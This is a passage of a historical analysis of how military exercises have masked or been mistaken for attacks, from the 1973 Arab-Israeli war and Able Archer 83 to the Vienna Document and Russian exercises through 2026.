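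That day military intelligence also distributed a review of the situation as of 10:00. It listed so many signs of attack that an experienced reader should have concluded that both armies were ready and about to strike. According to paragraph 40, the Egyptian deployment at the canal appeared to be preparation for an offensive, but the probability of renewed fighting was low because there had been "no change" in how Egypt judged the balance of forces. By then, five of the six senior analysts for Syria and Egypt thought war was certain or highly likely, but the generals and ministers who read the review did not know this.

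Paragraph 40 dismissed the signs on the grounds that Egypt was too weak in the air to want a war, which was the Concept. The dismissal was not based on the Egyptians having massed at the canal before and gone home, and this matters for judging what effect the exercises had.

### The decision of 6 October

Shortly after 04:30 on 6 October, Zeira passed on a definite warning that Egypt and Syria would attack at 18:00 that day. It came from Israel's best source in Egypt, whom the head of the Mossad had met in London during the night. The hour was wrong, because the two countries had settled on 14:05 three days earlier. The Syrians had wanted to attack at dawn and the Egyptians at dusk.

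Within half an hour, Elazar recommended a full mobilization and a pre-emptive air strike, but the ministers did not discuss this until 08:05. Elazar then asked for the whole air force and four armoured divisions, between 100,000 and 120,000 people. Dayan thought two divisions and 70,000 people were enough to defend both fronts. Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* confirms that the military experts disagreed about the extent of the call-up. Meir sided with Elazar on the reserves and with Dayan against the air strike, which would have made Israel look like the aggressor to the Americans. The Jewish Virtual Library calls the result a partial call-up, which may also be accurate, since even Elazar's larger figure fell short of the full mobilization he had wanted at dawn.

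The meeting ended at 09:20, so about half of the nine and a half hours between the warning and the attack had passed before the government decided how many people to call up. The reservists were still on their way to their units when the shelling began. At noon the Israelis had 177 tanks and 44 guns on the Golan. Gawrych judges that the reinforcements Elazar had sent since 26 September saved the heights from certain capture.

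### The American estimate

American analysts made the same mistake, though they had less reason to be weary because the United States had paid nothing for the May mobilization. On 4 October they still thought major hostilities unlikely, and an assessment published on the day the war began argued that an Egyptian attack made little sense and a Syrian one would be suicidal.

American analysts had been more worried in the spring. In a National Intelligence Estimate of 17 May, the most formal kind of American assessment, they wrote that if diplomacy disappointed Sadat again, he might be unable to resist using force, and that if he attacked, he would do so in spite of the military consequences, largely as he did in October. By the end of September the evidence was much stronger. A report from the middle of the month described a joint Syrian and Egyptian operation in which the forces would move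 under the guise of training. Penney quotes a CIA report of 29 September that described a Syrian assault on an 80-kilometre front, named the divisions already in place and noted that brigade commanders had their orders.

The American estimate of the danger fell even as the evidence grew stronger. This looks like desensitization, and the false alarm in May may have contributed to it. But by October the CIA's new director, William Colby, was reorganizing how the agency produced estimates, and several of its most knowledgeable Middle East specialists had moved to other work. The people who played down the danger in October may not have been the ones who saw it in May. The Americans also relied heavily on Israel's judgement of its own security, so the agreement between the two governments was much weaker confirmation than each of them thought.

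American intelligence agencies completed a post-mortem in December 1973 and declassified it in 2009. It called the prewar intelligence "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate" and analysts' conclusions plainly wrong. It added that what seemed clear afterwards could not have seemed as clear at the time.

### How much the exercises explain

According to Egyptian accounts, the surprise resulted from a detailed deception plan. Tovy calls it Operation Spark and traces it to Soviet practice, with the manoeuvres before the invasion of Czechoslovakia as one model. Besides holding the exercise, the Egyptians leaked stories about poor maintenance and quarrels with Syria. They spread rumours that Sadat was ill, announced a sailing race for naval officers and invited the Romanian defence minister to Cairo for 8 October. On the morning of the attack, soldiers posed as fishermen on the canal bank.

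Most of this evidence comes from generals and politicians who wrote after a success and had reason to make it look planned. Some supposed deceptions may not have been deceptions. Egypt's diplomatic contacts with Washington helped persuade Israel that Sadat had given up on war, but the foreign minister who conducted them knew nothing of the plan, and Tovy thinks it is impossible to say whether Sadat meant them as deception or as a real alternative. Gawrych attributes much of the success to Israeli overconfidence.

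Sheffy argues in *Overcoming Strategic Weakness* that the deception aimed only to shorten the warning Israel received and delay its decision to respond. This fits the events better than the idea that Egypt hid its army, because Israeli military intelligence saw the troops and recorded them. Egypt only needed Israel to put off calling up its reserves until it was too late, and it succeeded by a margin of a few hours.

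Egypt and Syria massed their forces at the same time, but only Egypt could present its build-up as an annual exercise. The Syrian build-up alarmed the Israelis from 26 September and led Elazar to send tanks from Sinai to the Golan that week. The Egyptian build-up caused much less concern, so the cover seems to have worked, though the fronts differed in other ways too. In the south the Israelis had a canal some 200 metres wide in front of them and a desert behind, and the air battle of 13 September had already turned their attention to Syria.

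Repetition also made the Israelis less attentive to details. To get tanks across the canal, the Egyptians first had to cut gaps in a sand embankment more than 20 metres high on the Israeli side, which Israeli planners thought would take at least 24 hours. An Egyptian officer had suggested washing the sand away with water pumps, which cut the time to about two hours. The Egyptians practised with the pumps in plain view during their exercises, but the Israelis, who no longer expected to learn much from watching, apparently failed to see what the pumps meant.

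None of this shows that the exercises caused the low estimate. The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry into the failure, put the blame mainly on the Concept. Zeira rated war unlikely in both May and October, so the exercises had little room to lower his estimate. Desensitization is a much better description of the commanders and ministers above him, whose response did change. In May they overruled him and mobilized at considerable expense, but in October they waited for his assessment until the morning the war began.

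The two explanations also reinforced each other. Rein, who edited the volume containing Tovy's chapter, calls the idea that it is easier to keep an enemy in a belief he already holds than to give him a new one the Magruder principle. Analysts could attribute Egypt's activity to its annual exercises and rely on the Concept to explain why Egypt would go no further. Without the Concept, military intelligence might have asked why this exercise had so much more radio traffic than usual, and if Egypt had held no exercises, analysts would have had only the Concept to explain away a concentration of force on the canal.

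By September 1973 the Concept was weak even by its own criteria. Gawrych writes that in the middle of that month the Soviet Union supplied Egypt with a small number of long-range Scud missiles, one of the two things Egypt was supposedly waiting for. These were too few to provide the deterrent Egypt was thought to need, but their arrival was a reason to re-examine the Concept.

Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli scholar who has written extensively on the failure, puts more emphasis on individuals. In the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Studies An Anthology*, he argues that there were ample warnings, and that Zeira and the senior analysts who agreed with him held to the old belief until the last moment. The Agranat Commission also faulted individuals, and recommended removing Zeira, his head of research and the head of the Egyptian branch. But it also wanted to end military intelligence's monopoly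 on national assessments, which would make sense only if the fault went beyond a few people.

Which view fits better depends on the date. On 30 September the general staff accepted that war was unlikely, and a different head of intelligence would probably have said much the same. By 5 October most of the specialists had changed their minds. If the head of intelligence had simply reported that they disagreed, Elazar and Tal would have had what they needed to ask for the reserves a day earlier, so Bar-Joseph's explanation is strongest for the last day before the war.

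### Whether May was a feint

Sadat wrote in his memoirs that he had never intended to attack in May and had staged the alarm to make Israel mobilize. If so, this was deliberate conditioning, and Israel's leaders reacted to the next alarm much as he would have hoped. But Sadat was crediting himself with foresight after the war, and Tovy considers it unclear whether Egypt meant to go to war that May.

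There is some evidence that Sadat really planned to attack in May. Egyptian staff officers had been working on the crossing since November 1972, and by April Sadat had a firm alliance with Asad. Penney reports that CIA sources had access that spring to at least part of a Syrian plan to assault the Golan, and that on 14 May one source said well-informed Egyptians were convinced that Sadat was serious. But Gawrych dates the Egyptian army's readiness for a limited war to about eight months after Sadiq's dismissal, which would be June. Sadat may have prepared to attack in May and then put it off, or he may have wanted to see whether a threat of war would prompt Washington to act first. He could leave the decision to attack open for weeks, as the Politburo had done with its armies around Czechoslovakia.

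The Egyptians do not seem to have been pleased with the Israeli reaction. Tovy describes the Blue-White alert as a problem for them, because they now had to make Israeli intelligence complacent again before they could attack. The team that ran the deception began work only several months before the war. The alert had also left Israel better prepared to fight on two fronts. Egypt would have had little reason to provoke that deliberately if it meant to catch Israel unprepared. A postponed attack, or one that Sadat had not yet decided on, explains the mobilization more easily than a feint does.

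## Cold War fears of an attack launched from an exercise

NATO had the same problem in Germany that Israel had on the Suez Canal. It expected the Warsaw Pact to attack across the border between East and West Germany, but most of its troops lived some distance from the positions they would have to defend. Most of the Dutch corps, for example, lived in the Netherlands. In 1974, Soviet planners calculated that NATO, starting without an alert, could put light covering units forward within six hours, but would need up to two days to deploy its main first line and three days to fly in two more divisions from the United States. American analysts thought the Soviets tended to overrate NATO's speed.

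Pact armies held large exercises near this border every year, and each spring and autumn the Soviet army in East Germany exchanged its trained conscripts for new ones, so tank columns and troop trains were normal there. In 1975 the two sides agreed to announce their largest manoeuvres, but an army could still attack from an announced exercise.

### How many days of warning

For years American estimates had described the main threat as an offensive by 85 to 90 divisions after weeks of preparation. Many of those divisions would have come from the Soviet Union, and NATO would almost certainly have noticed them. The *National Intelligence Estimate 11-14-75*, issued in September 1975, dropped the assumption that a large reinforcement had to come first. The CIA's *Soviet Concepts for Initial Military Operations Against NATO in Central Europe* (1977) explained the change partly by the risk that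 a long build-up might provoke NATO into building up as well, or even striking first, and the Soviets would lose much of the initiative.

Sam Nunn and Dewey Bartlett, both members of the Senate Armed Services Committee, went further. In *NATO and the new Soviet threat* (1977), they concluded that the Pact could launch a conventional attack with little or no build-up or warning. *A Cut in Tank Production* (1977), a paper from the Association of the US Army (AUSA), summarizes their case. The Pact had three times as many tanks as NATO, and Soviet factories built about 2,770 a year against an American average of 469. The United States had also given up some of its own tanks to resupply Israel in 1973. The association had an interest in the argument, since it was protesting a proposal to cut 210 tanks from that year's order of 859.

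The intelligence agencies replied in April 1978 with a National Intelligence Estimate, the CIA's *Warsaw Pact Concepts and Capabilities for Going to War in Europe* (1978). It described four ways the Pact might start a war. A "front" here is a wartime grouping of several armies with their own air support.

| Attack | Ground divisions | Preparation | Warning for NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing start | 10–15 Soviet, perhaps several East German | Under 24 hours | Hours at most |
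| Two fronts | About 40 | About 4 days | 3 days or more |
| Three fronts | 50–60 | About 8 days | 7 days or more |
| Five fronts | About 90 | About two weeks | About 12 days |

In the two middle rows, the warning time is the preparation time minus one day, because the agencies were confident of noticing a full alert within a day. They did not expect this strategic warning to show whether or where the Pact would attack.

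The estimate agreed with the senators that a standing-start attack was possible, and conceded that analysts might not reach a firm conclusion before fighting began. But it saw "virtually no chance" that Moscow would choose this option. The attackers would have incomplete supply lines and no proper command structure, and the rest of the Soviet forces, including the nuclear ones, would be unready for what might follow. NATO would begin to mobilize at almost the same moment. The estimate's conclusion was mostly about what the Pact would want to do, so it was compatible with the senators' claims about what the Pact could do.

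The agencies disagreed about what might lead the Soviets to attack after only four days of preparation. The CIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought the Soviets would do so only if they believed NATO was about to attack them. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the NSA and the intelligence chiefs of the army, navy and air force thought a serious political dispute might be enough if NATO began to mobilize to strengthen its bargaining position. Only the army's intelligence chief considered four to eight days the most likely interval between the start of preparations and the attack.

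All these figures assumed that the Pact would start from its normal peacetime posture. The estimate also covered a gradual build-up over weeks or months, in which the early steps might be hard to tell from routine improvements or exercises. According to the estimate, this would shorten the final preparations by perhaps a day or a little more, and NATO would still notice the last move to full readiness. By then the agencies would already have issued warnings, "probably repeatedly". The estimate treats this as an advantage. Ministers who had already received several warnings might disagree, and the estimate does not cover how they would react to another.

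It gave more attention to the problem of cover. It said that moving 15 divisions to the border would be difficult or impossible to pass off as an exercise for long. But an attack that needs less than a day of preparation needs cover only briefly.

British ministers shared this worry. *Mearsheimer's folly*, an article on whether NATO could have held, quotes a 1980 warning from the defence secretary, Francis Pym, to the prime minister. Pym thought a short-notice attack and the prospect of a short war were much more attractive to the Soviet Union.

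### Poland, 1980–81

In *The Soviet Decision to Invade Czechoslovakia* (1975), a US Naval War College study, Guth judged NATO's restraint in 1968 correct but added that Moscow could exploit the same restraint in a later crisis to mask a first strike on Western Europe. In the next big alarm, however, when Soviet divisions began to move around Poland, Washington mainly feared an invasion of Poland, itself a Pact member.

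Strikes over food prices in the summer of 1980 had led to the creation of Solidarity, a trade union independent of the Communist Party, and Moscow wanted the Polish government to suppress it. In early November, just before a court ruled on the union's legal status, Warsaw and Moscow announced that their troops had been exercising together in Poland. Polish television showed film of tanks among trees in full leaf and soldiers in summer uniform, although the weather was cold and snowy. Western reporters called the exercises fake (MacEachin, 2000, *US Intelligence and the Polish Crisis 1980–1981*).

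MacEachin, who had worked on the crisis as a CIA analyst, and his colleagues believed that Polish soldiers would not fire on Polish workers and might well resist a Soviet invasion. If so, Moscow would need about 30 divisions, and the CIA expected to see them assembling two to three weeks before an invasion. But cloud covered much of the western Soviet Union through late November and early December. By 4 December the analysts knew the condition of only 11 of the 25 divisions there most likely to take part, and only two of the 11 had mobilized.

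On 2 December Stansfield Turner, the director of the CIA, told President Carter that he believed the Soviets were preparing their forces to intervene in Poland, though he did not know whether they had decided to. An accompanying memorandum, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the crisis, described preparations for an unscheduled joint exercise and warned that it "could also serve as cover for an intervention". The next day Carter wrote privately to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and then warned in public that using force in Poland would badly damage relations.

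A much more alarming report came from Colonel Ryszard Kuklinski, an officer on the Polish General Staff who was spying for the United States. The Wilson Center's *Report Warning of Soviet intervention* (1980) reproduces his message, which says that Polish officers had endorsed a plan to admit Soviet, East German and Czechoslovak forces "under the pretext of maneuvers", with 18 divisions, 15 of them Soviet, ready to cross the border on 8 December. Turner telephoned this to the White House at 09:10 on 5 December. The Pact's leaders had finished a meeting in Moscow an hour and forty minutes earlier, having agreed to let the Poles try to solve the problem themselves.

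U.S. officials did not know what the leaders had agreed. On 6 December Turner told senior officials that the Soviets would enter Poland on Monday or Tuesday. The officials doubted that Polish leaders would collude to that extent, and they advised against a public statement, partly because a mistaken one would cause needless panic and damage the administration's credibility.

Two pieces of news helped to change the minds of Carter's advisers on 7 December. During their meeting with him, Turner took a call and then reported a joint decision to invade. A news agency then began to transmit a Soviet announcement of some joint Soviet-Polish military activity, but the text broke off. It looked like the announcement of the cover exercise, but it was the announcement of November's fake exercise, which the agency's computer had sent out again by mistake. When the CIA's analysts received the full text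 of the report Turner had relayed, they found no mention of a joint decision. By then the White House had probably already announced that preparations for a possible intervention "appear to have been completed".

There was no invasion. When the cloud cleared in mid-December, satellite photographs showed that only three regular ground divisions in the western Soviet Union had fully mobilized.

It is still uncertain what kind of false alarm this was. East German and Czechoslovak documents describe the December operation as an exercise, and two of them list only four Soviet divisions from the western Soviet Union. MacEachin thinks Kuklinski probably saw the full plan for supporting a crackdown, which was to include the exercise. He also points out that Brezhnev was due to start a state visit to India on 8 December, which would have made invading an ally that day awkward. A source told the White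 House later that month that Moscow had postponed the invasion because it feared Western sanctions. Carter's statement of 7 December came too late to have caused any postponement, but his warnings of 3 December could have contributed.

The Soviets went ahead with a command and communications exercise on 8 December and kept it running into the spring of 1981 to maintain the pressure on Warsaw. The new Reagan administration then issued its own, somewhat milder warnings. On 30 March *The New York Times* reported that Secretary of State Alexander Haig was troubled by troop movements on the Polish border. Within a week officials were telling the newspaper that the build-up did not necessarily signal a move on Poland, and again no invasion followed.

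On the evening of 12 December 1981, the Polish government sent its own soldiers and police to arrest Solidarity's leaders and impose martial law. Washington had said nothing in public for six weeks, although Kuklinski had been supplying details of the plan for more than a year.

### What the Polish alarms did to the next warning

The American response went from loud to muted to silent, as the cry-wolf effect would predict. MacEachin gives a different explanation in his summary of the study (2001), writing that analysts and officials did not believe the Poles would or could use their own army against a mass movement without a Soviet invasion. They had believed this since the summer of 1980, before any alarm had proved false. In December 1981, Washington saw none of the signs it had learned to watch for, because the Soviet forces near Poland were not preparing even a small supporting force.

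The alarms may have contributed indirectly by focusing attention on Soviet divisions. Between mid-1980 and martial law, the CIA's daily intelligence bulletin carried some 400 items on Poland, about five a week, and a reader could easily have missed the plans for a Polish crackdown among them. According to Nelson's retrospective account, however, the US Army's intelligence staff in Europe dismissed the warnings of imminent invasion and drew attention to the martial law planning from October 1980.

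General Wojciech Jaruzelski, who led the crackdown, said afterwards that he knew Washington had information on his plans and took its silence as acceptance of the crackdown as a lesser evil than a Soviet invasion. This account suits him because it shifts some of the responsibility to Washington. But the silence was easier to misunderstand because the US government had already protested loudly about Poland twice.

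The first alarm was so strong partly because critics had accused the agencies, a year earlier, of equivocating before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. MacEachin recalls that senior intelligence officials were clearly inclined to "err on the high side". Warning services become readier to raise an alarm after a missed attack and more reluctant after a false alarm.

### RYaN and Able Archer 83

Soviet leaders feared that NATO would use an exercise to launch an attack, as they had done against Czechoslovakia. They also remembered June 1941, when Germany attacked the Soviet Union, which had received plenty of warning. Each autumn, NATO rehearsed reinforcing West Germany by flying in thousands of soldiers from the United States. In 1983 the alliance was also about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. These could reach targets in the western Soviet Union in roughly ten minutes.

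In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, announced a programme to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. Its name, RYaN, came from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Western historians know it largely through Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain and later published some of the programme's instructions. The KGB asked its officers abroad to count lighted windows and parked cars at government buildings in the evening, watch the movements of senior officials, and look for blood drives.

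Most of these were poor indicators, since officials work late for many reasons. The programme also rewarded alarming reports. According to Gordievsky, officers in London did not believe an attack was coming, but they reported what Moscow had asked for, and Moscow then treated the reports as grounds for concern. The officers followed their readers' expectations more than their own beliefs, as American analysts had when they dropped their forecast for Laos in 1969.

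Able Archer was an annual NATO exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise ran from 7 to 11 November and included changes that an observer familiar with earlier years would have noticed. NATO used new message formats, and the staff simulated every stage of alert up to general war.

Soviet forces reacted more strongly than in earlier years. They halted most military flights from 4 to 10 November, apparently to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat, and put nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of this activity but advised his commander against raising the American alert level because he thought the evidence was too weak.

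American analysts played down the episode at first. In a special estimate of May 1984, they judged that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war and that much of their alarmed language was propaganda. Perroots was unhappy with this, and a letter he wrote as he retired in 1989 helped to prompt a review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. In its 1990 report, declassified in 2015, the board concluded that the Soviets had been genuinely worried and that some of their forces had been preparing to pre-empt or answer an attack launched under cover of the exercise. It also concluded that the United States might have unknowingly put relations with Moscow on a hair trigger. The board called Perroots's decision fortunate but ill-informed.

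Several historians think this is exaggerated. Vojtech Mastny found little trace of a crisis in the Pact's records. Simon Miles argued in 2020 that RYaN was still being set up in 1983 and that Soviet-bloc intelligence recognized Able Archer as an exercise. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, later said he had reported that no attack was coming. However, a former senior officer of the Soviet missile forces has recalled that some units went on raised alert.

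The two accounts partly concern different people, since the board's best evidence is about aircraft and units and the sceptics' best evidence is about political leaders. A Soviet air commander only had to think an attack possible to keep his aircraft on the ground and ready for a week, much as Israel's chief of staff had prepared for war in May 1973 while thinking it unlikely. The activity shows that Soviet forces took precautions, but nobody has produced the evidence about the leaders needed to support the claim that the world came close to nuclear war.

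### Over-alert watchers and the cost of a mistake

Few of these observers seem to have been desensitized to exercises. The Soviets had seen Able Archer before but were more alarmed by it in 1983, and Washington treated the unscheduled manoeuvres around Poland as possible cover for an attack from the start. Each side feared the other's intentions so strongly that a harmless exercise did little to reassure it, and both had recent or vivid memories of an attack they had failed to anticipate.

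Repetition did weaken the Western response to one kind of signal, Soviet rhetoric. Moscow had denounced NATO's plans for war so often that American analysts in 1984 had good reason to discount another denunciation, but the board thought in 1990 that they had discounted it too heavily.

For NATO, ignoring a real attack could have meant losing much of West Germany before reinforcements arrived, and then having to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But responding to a false alarm could also have had far worse consequences in Germany than it had in Israel in May 1973. If the five agencies that thought the Soviets might attack to forestall a NATO mobilization were right, a false alarm in Bonn or Brussels could have provoked a real attack.

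The consequences of a mistake were more lopsided for the Soviet side. Soviet leaders might lose their command posts and many of their missiles within minutes if they missed a real first strike, but they might launch first if they believed in a strike that was not coming. On 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would begin with far more missiles.

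Perroots had less information in November. He did not know how the Soviets understood the exercise, and under the usual rule of matching the other side's alert, he would have responded. If he had, Soviet watchers looking for an attack hidden in Able Archer would have seen real American aircraft going on alert during the exercise.

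## Agreements to announce and observe exercises

Able Archer alarmed Soviet forces partly because they had to guess its purpose. European governments had begun to reduce such guesswork in the 1970s through confidence-building measures, which are agreed steps, such as announcing exercises or admitting observers, that states take to show they are not preparing to attack. If states must announce large exercises weeks ahead, an unannounced one becomes a warning sign again. Letting foreign officers watch the announced exercises makes them harder to use as cover for an attack.

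The border example shows roughly how much notice helps. When the neighbour mobilized in half of all quiet months, a mobilization implied a 1.8% chance of attack. Suppose the neighbour announces nine in ten of its exercises, so that an unannounced mobilization occurs in only 5% of quiet months. If it would never announce a mobilization for an attack, the chance of attack after an unannounced mobilization rises to about 15%. If there is a 50% chance that it would disguise an attack as an announced exercise, the figure rises only to about 8%. The chance of attack after an announced exercise is then 1%, the same as in an average month, so watchers still need a way to check announced exercises.

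### Helsinki, Stockholm and Vienna

The main agreements come from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which now has 57 members, including Russia and the United States. It began as a conference whose 35 participants signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975. The OSCE traces the Act's rule on exercises to a fear that states could use recurrent large manoeuvres to launch a surprise attack. A NATO paper on the talks cites concerns about the Soviet tendency to put military pressure on other European states and about ambiguous Soviet military activities. Both concerns fit Soviet conduct toward Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1968.

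The Helsinki rule was weak. According to a declassified U.S. State Department cable, one side proposed 60 days' notice of major manoeuvres and the other thought five was enough. They settled on 21 days for manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops, and on Soviet territory the rule covered only a strip 250 kilometres deep. Both superpowers wanted the measures to be voluntary. A British minister told Parliament in January 1976 that NATO had already announced seven exercises, including all those above the threshold (Hansard, 1976). In 1981 the Soviet Union announced Zapad-81 ("West-81"), an exercise of about 100,000 troops, but left out the troop numbers that the Final Act required.

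Negotiations on stricter rules opened in Stockholm in January 1984, ten weeks after Able Archer. According to the U.S. State Department's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, the two sides spent the first eighteen months arguing over whether to declare principles, as Moscow wanted, or agree on concrete measures. A deal became possible only in the late summer of 1986, when the Soviet Union accepted inspections on its own soil. American officers carried out the first one near Minsk a year later.

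The Vienna Document followed in 1990. Its members revised it several times and issued the current version in 2011. They lowered the thresholds and added a yearly exchange of data on forces and a procedure for questioning unusual activity. The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* lists the thresholds. Like the Stockholm rules, the agreement is politically but not legally binding.

| | Helsinki 1975 | Stockholm 1986 | Vienna 2011 |
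|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Size that requires notice | Over 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 heavy guns and mortars |
| Observers | If the host chooses | All members invited from 17,000 troops | All members invited from 13,000 troops |
| Annual calendar | None | By 15 November for the next year | Same |
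| Limits on size | None | Over 40,000 only if in the calendar, over 75,000 only if forecast two years ahead | Over 40,000 only once in three years |
| Inspections | None | Up to three a year in each state, no right of refusal | Same, plus visits to check the yearly data |
| Questions about unusual activity | None | A general right to "timely clarification" | Reply within 48 hours, then meetings |

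Under the Vienna procedure, a state worried by unscheduled activity outside another state's normal peacetime locations sends it a written request for an explanation. The other state faces no penalty if it does not reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the requesting state can ask for a meeting with the other state, and then for a meeting of all the members.

The Stockholm rules would have made the 1968 build-up much more awkward for Moscow. The Warsaw Pact would have had to give six weeks' notice of its June exercise instead of one, and observers could have watched the troops that overstayed, for as long as their number remained above the threshold.

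The rules would probably have helped Israel less in 1973, because Egypt did announce its exercise. Observers may talk to commanders and soldiers, but nearly all the Egyptian troops believed the cover story and would have repeated it in good faith. The host also guides the observers and need not show them restricted sites.

### Ways round the rules

A snap exercise is one held without advance notice, officially to test readiness, and the Stockholm Document exempts it from the 42-day notice rule. The state only has to announce it when the troops start to move, and need not invite observers unless it lasts more than 72 hours. The exemption is reasonable, because six weeks' notice would defeat the purpose of the test, but it also lets an army assemble within three days without foreign observers. The Vienna Document kept the exemption, and Russia brought back large snap exercises in 2013, holding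 one while it seized Crimea in 2014. Oleg Shakirov, a Russian analyst, discussed ways to make these exercises more transparent in a 2019 paper available on the website of the PIR Center (2022), a Moscow institute.

States can also avoid giving notice by splitting an exercise, because the rules count the troops in a single activity under a single operational command. An army can field 35,600 troops as four exercises of 8,900, each with its own headquarters, without having to notify anyone.

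Armies have shrunk since the Cold War, so some military activity is now too small to fall under the rules, even when no state is trying to evade them. In a 2010 article on updating the document, the OSCE noted that the dangerous deployments before the August 2008 war in Georgia had been too small to require observers. It added that members rushed to use up the three yearly inspections around January, leaving none for later in the year. A committee resolution proposed lower thresholds in 2012, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012), but the members have never agreed on them.

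The simplest way around these agreements is to declare too few troops. For Zapad-2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700, 300 short of the number that would have required them to invite observers from every member. Ben Hodges, then the commander of the US Army in Europe, said afterwards that the connected exercises had involved more than 40,000. Before they began, the German defence minister had spoken of over 100,000. Overestimates are a problem for the governments watching, because one that predicts 100,000 troops and sees 40,000 loses some credibility with its public.

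The reported size of Zapad-2025, held in Belarus and Russia from 12 to 16 September, depended heavily on what was counted. Belarus had first planned for about 13,000 participants. In May 2025 it said it would cut the number by nearly half and move the main events away from its western border, and by September it gave a figure of about 7,000, including about 1,000 Russians. Lithuanian officials expected about 30,000 across both countries. On the last day, President Putin said 100,000 were taking part at 41 sites.

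The gap between 7,000 and 100,000 shows how a state can announce a small exercise to its neighbours and a huge one to its own public at the same time. It does not prove a breach, because the smaller figure covers only Belarus, while Putin's covers all of Russia and its fleets, and he had good reason to make the exercise sound large. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Zapad against the West* (2025) treats Zapad as one part of a series that also included Belarusian mobilization drills in March and April, a Baltic Fleet exercise in May, a Northern Fleet exercise in August and an alliance exercise in early September. An inspector would have had to follow all of them to learn what the Russian and Belarusian armies could now do.

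### The questions of 2021 and 2022

Ukraine used the Vienna procedure in April 2021, when Russia was massing troops near Ukraine's border. Russia gave no explanation that satisfied Kyiv and stayed away from the meeting Ukraine called on 10 April. It said it was free to move forces within its own territory. Later that month it announced that the troops were returning to base, and no attack followed.

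In January 2022, as Russian forces gathered again, Latvia asked to inspect an area in Russia, and Russia refused, citing Covid-19, according to the encyclopaedia article *Vienna Document*. On 10 February, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania formally questioned Belarus about Allied Resolve, a joint exercise with Russia that began that day. NATO expected about 30,000 Russian troops to be in Belarus for the exercise. Russia and Belarus maintained that it was too small to require notice.

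Ukraine sent its own request to Russia on 11 February. Two days later its foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, said that Russia had not replied, and he asked for a meeting within 48 hours. Russia did not attend that meeting or the meeting of all members on 18 February.

The Belarusian defence minister, Viktor Khrenin, spoke to his Ukrainian counterpart on 14 February 2022, and they agreed that each country's military attaché could observe the other's current exercise. The Ukrainian minister described the call as a positive signal. On 24 February, Russian columns advanced towards Kyiv from Belarus.

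### What a refusal is worth

Critics of such agreements argue that they bind only states that are not planning a war. Russia's conduct in February 2022 supports this argument, since it ignored every request and faced no additional penalty for doing so. Defenders usually reply that a state with nothing to hide can easily prove it, so a refusal reveals that the state is hiding something.

How much a refusal reveals depends on how often states refuse when they are not planning an attack. If a state preparing for war refuses 95% of the time and one that is not refuses 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 19. If peaceful states refuse half the time, it is 1.9, about as weak as the mobilization on the border with an exercise every other month. Refusals, like exercises, become weaker warnings when they are repeated and no attack follows, and by February 2022 Russia's were probably nearer the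 second case. Russia had stayed away from Ukraine's meeting in April 2021, and no invasion had followed. The pandemic had also led many governments to suspend inspections, so Russia had a plausible innocent explanation for turning the Latvians away.

Ukraine's questions still had some use because they put Russia's silence on record in front of every OSCE member, including governments that doubted the American warnings. They probably added little to those warnings, because Washington had its own satellite photographs and other intelligence. Inspections matter more to a country such as Latvia, which has no reconnaissance satellites and would otherwise have to rely on its allies' reports of what is across the border.

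The critics also overlook cases in which nobody is planning a war. NATO was not going to attack in November 1983, so it would have followed a notification rule even if only states with peaceful intentions did. Advance notice of that year's changes to Able Archer, and a few Soviet officers observing the exercise, might have kept the Soviet aircraft off alert, though an air force convinced that the West was lying would have discounted both. Poland in December 1980 was a harder case because the Soviet Union wanted its exercise to look threatening.

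Even the evasions suggest that the rules had some influence on Russia, since a government wholly indifferent to them would not have bothered to declare 12,700 troops rather than 40,000. But Russia respected the rules only in its paperwork, and its neighbours could not learn from that how many troops were there.

### The system in 2025 and 2026

Russia has not formally withdrawn from the Vienna Document but has largely stopped applying it. Members could still inspect during the fighting of 2014. By that October, 27 states had taken part in 19 verification visits in Ukraine, and 11 states had taken part in five visits in Russia, although inspectors could not enter the areas that Kyiv had lost. In 2023 Russia stopped supplying its yearly data. It now refuses requests so regularly that its neighbours could learn almost nothing from another refusal about when an attack might come.

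Under the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011*, members were to reissue the document at least every five years. They missed the dates in 2016 and 2021, and the next falls at the end of 2026. Western governments wanted lower thresholds and stricter rules, while Russia wanted them to apply the existing text. Related treaties have also broken down. Vindobona's *OSCE Security Conference in Vienna Seeks New Approaches to Arms Control* (2026) reports that the OSCE's secretary general, at a conference in June 2026, proposed replacing the rigid exchange of past data with a shared, regularly updated picture of military activity. That would require Russia to supply information it now withholds.

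Both sides continue to appeal to the rules. During Zapad-2025, the EEAS's *Statement by the HRVP on behalf of the EU* (2025) called on Russia and Belarus to comply fully with the Vienna Document. A week after the exercise ended, a Russian delegate raised the exercise at the OSCE in a statement titled *Russia's military transparency and NATO countries' provocative military activities*. Novosti's *ZAPAD SE ZAGLAVLJUJE U MILITARIZACIJI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the head of the Russian delegation accused Western countries of ending a series of OSCE military agreements and urged NATO to use the mechanisms for de-escalation.

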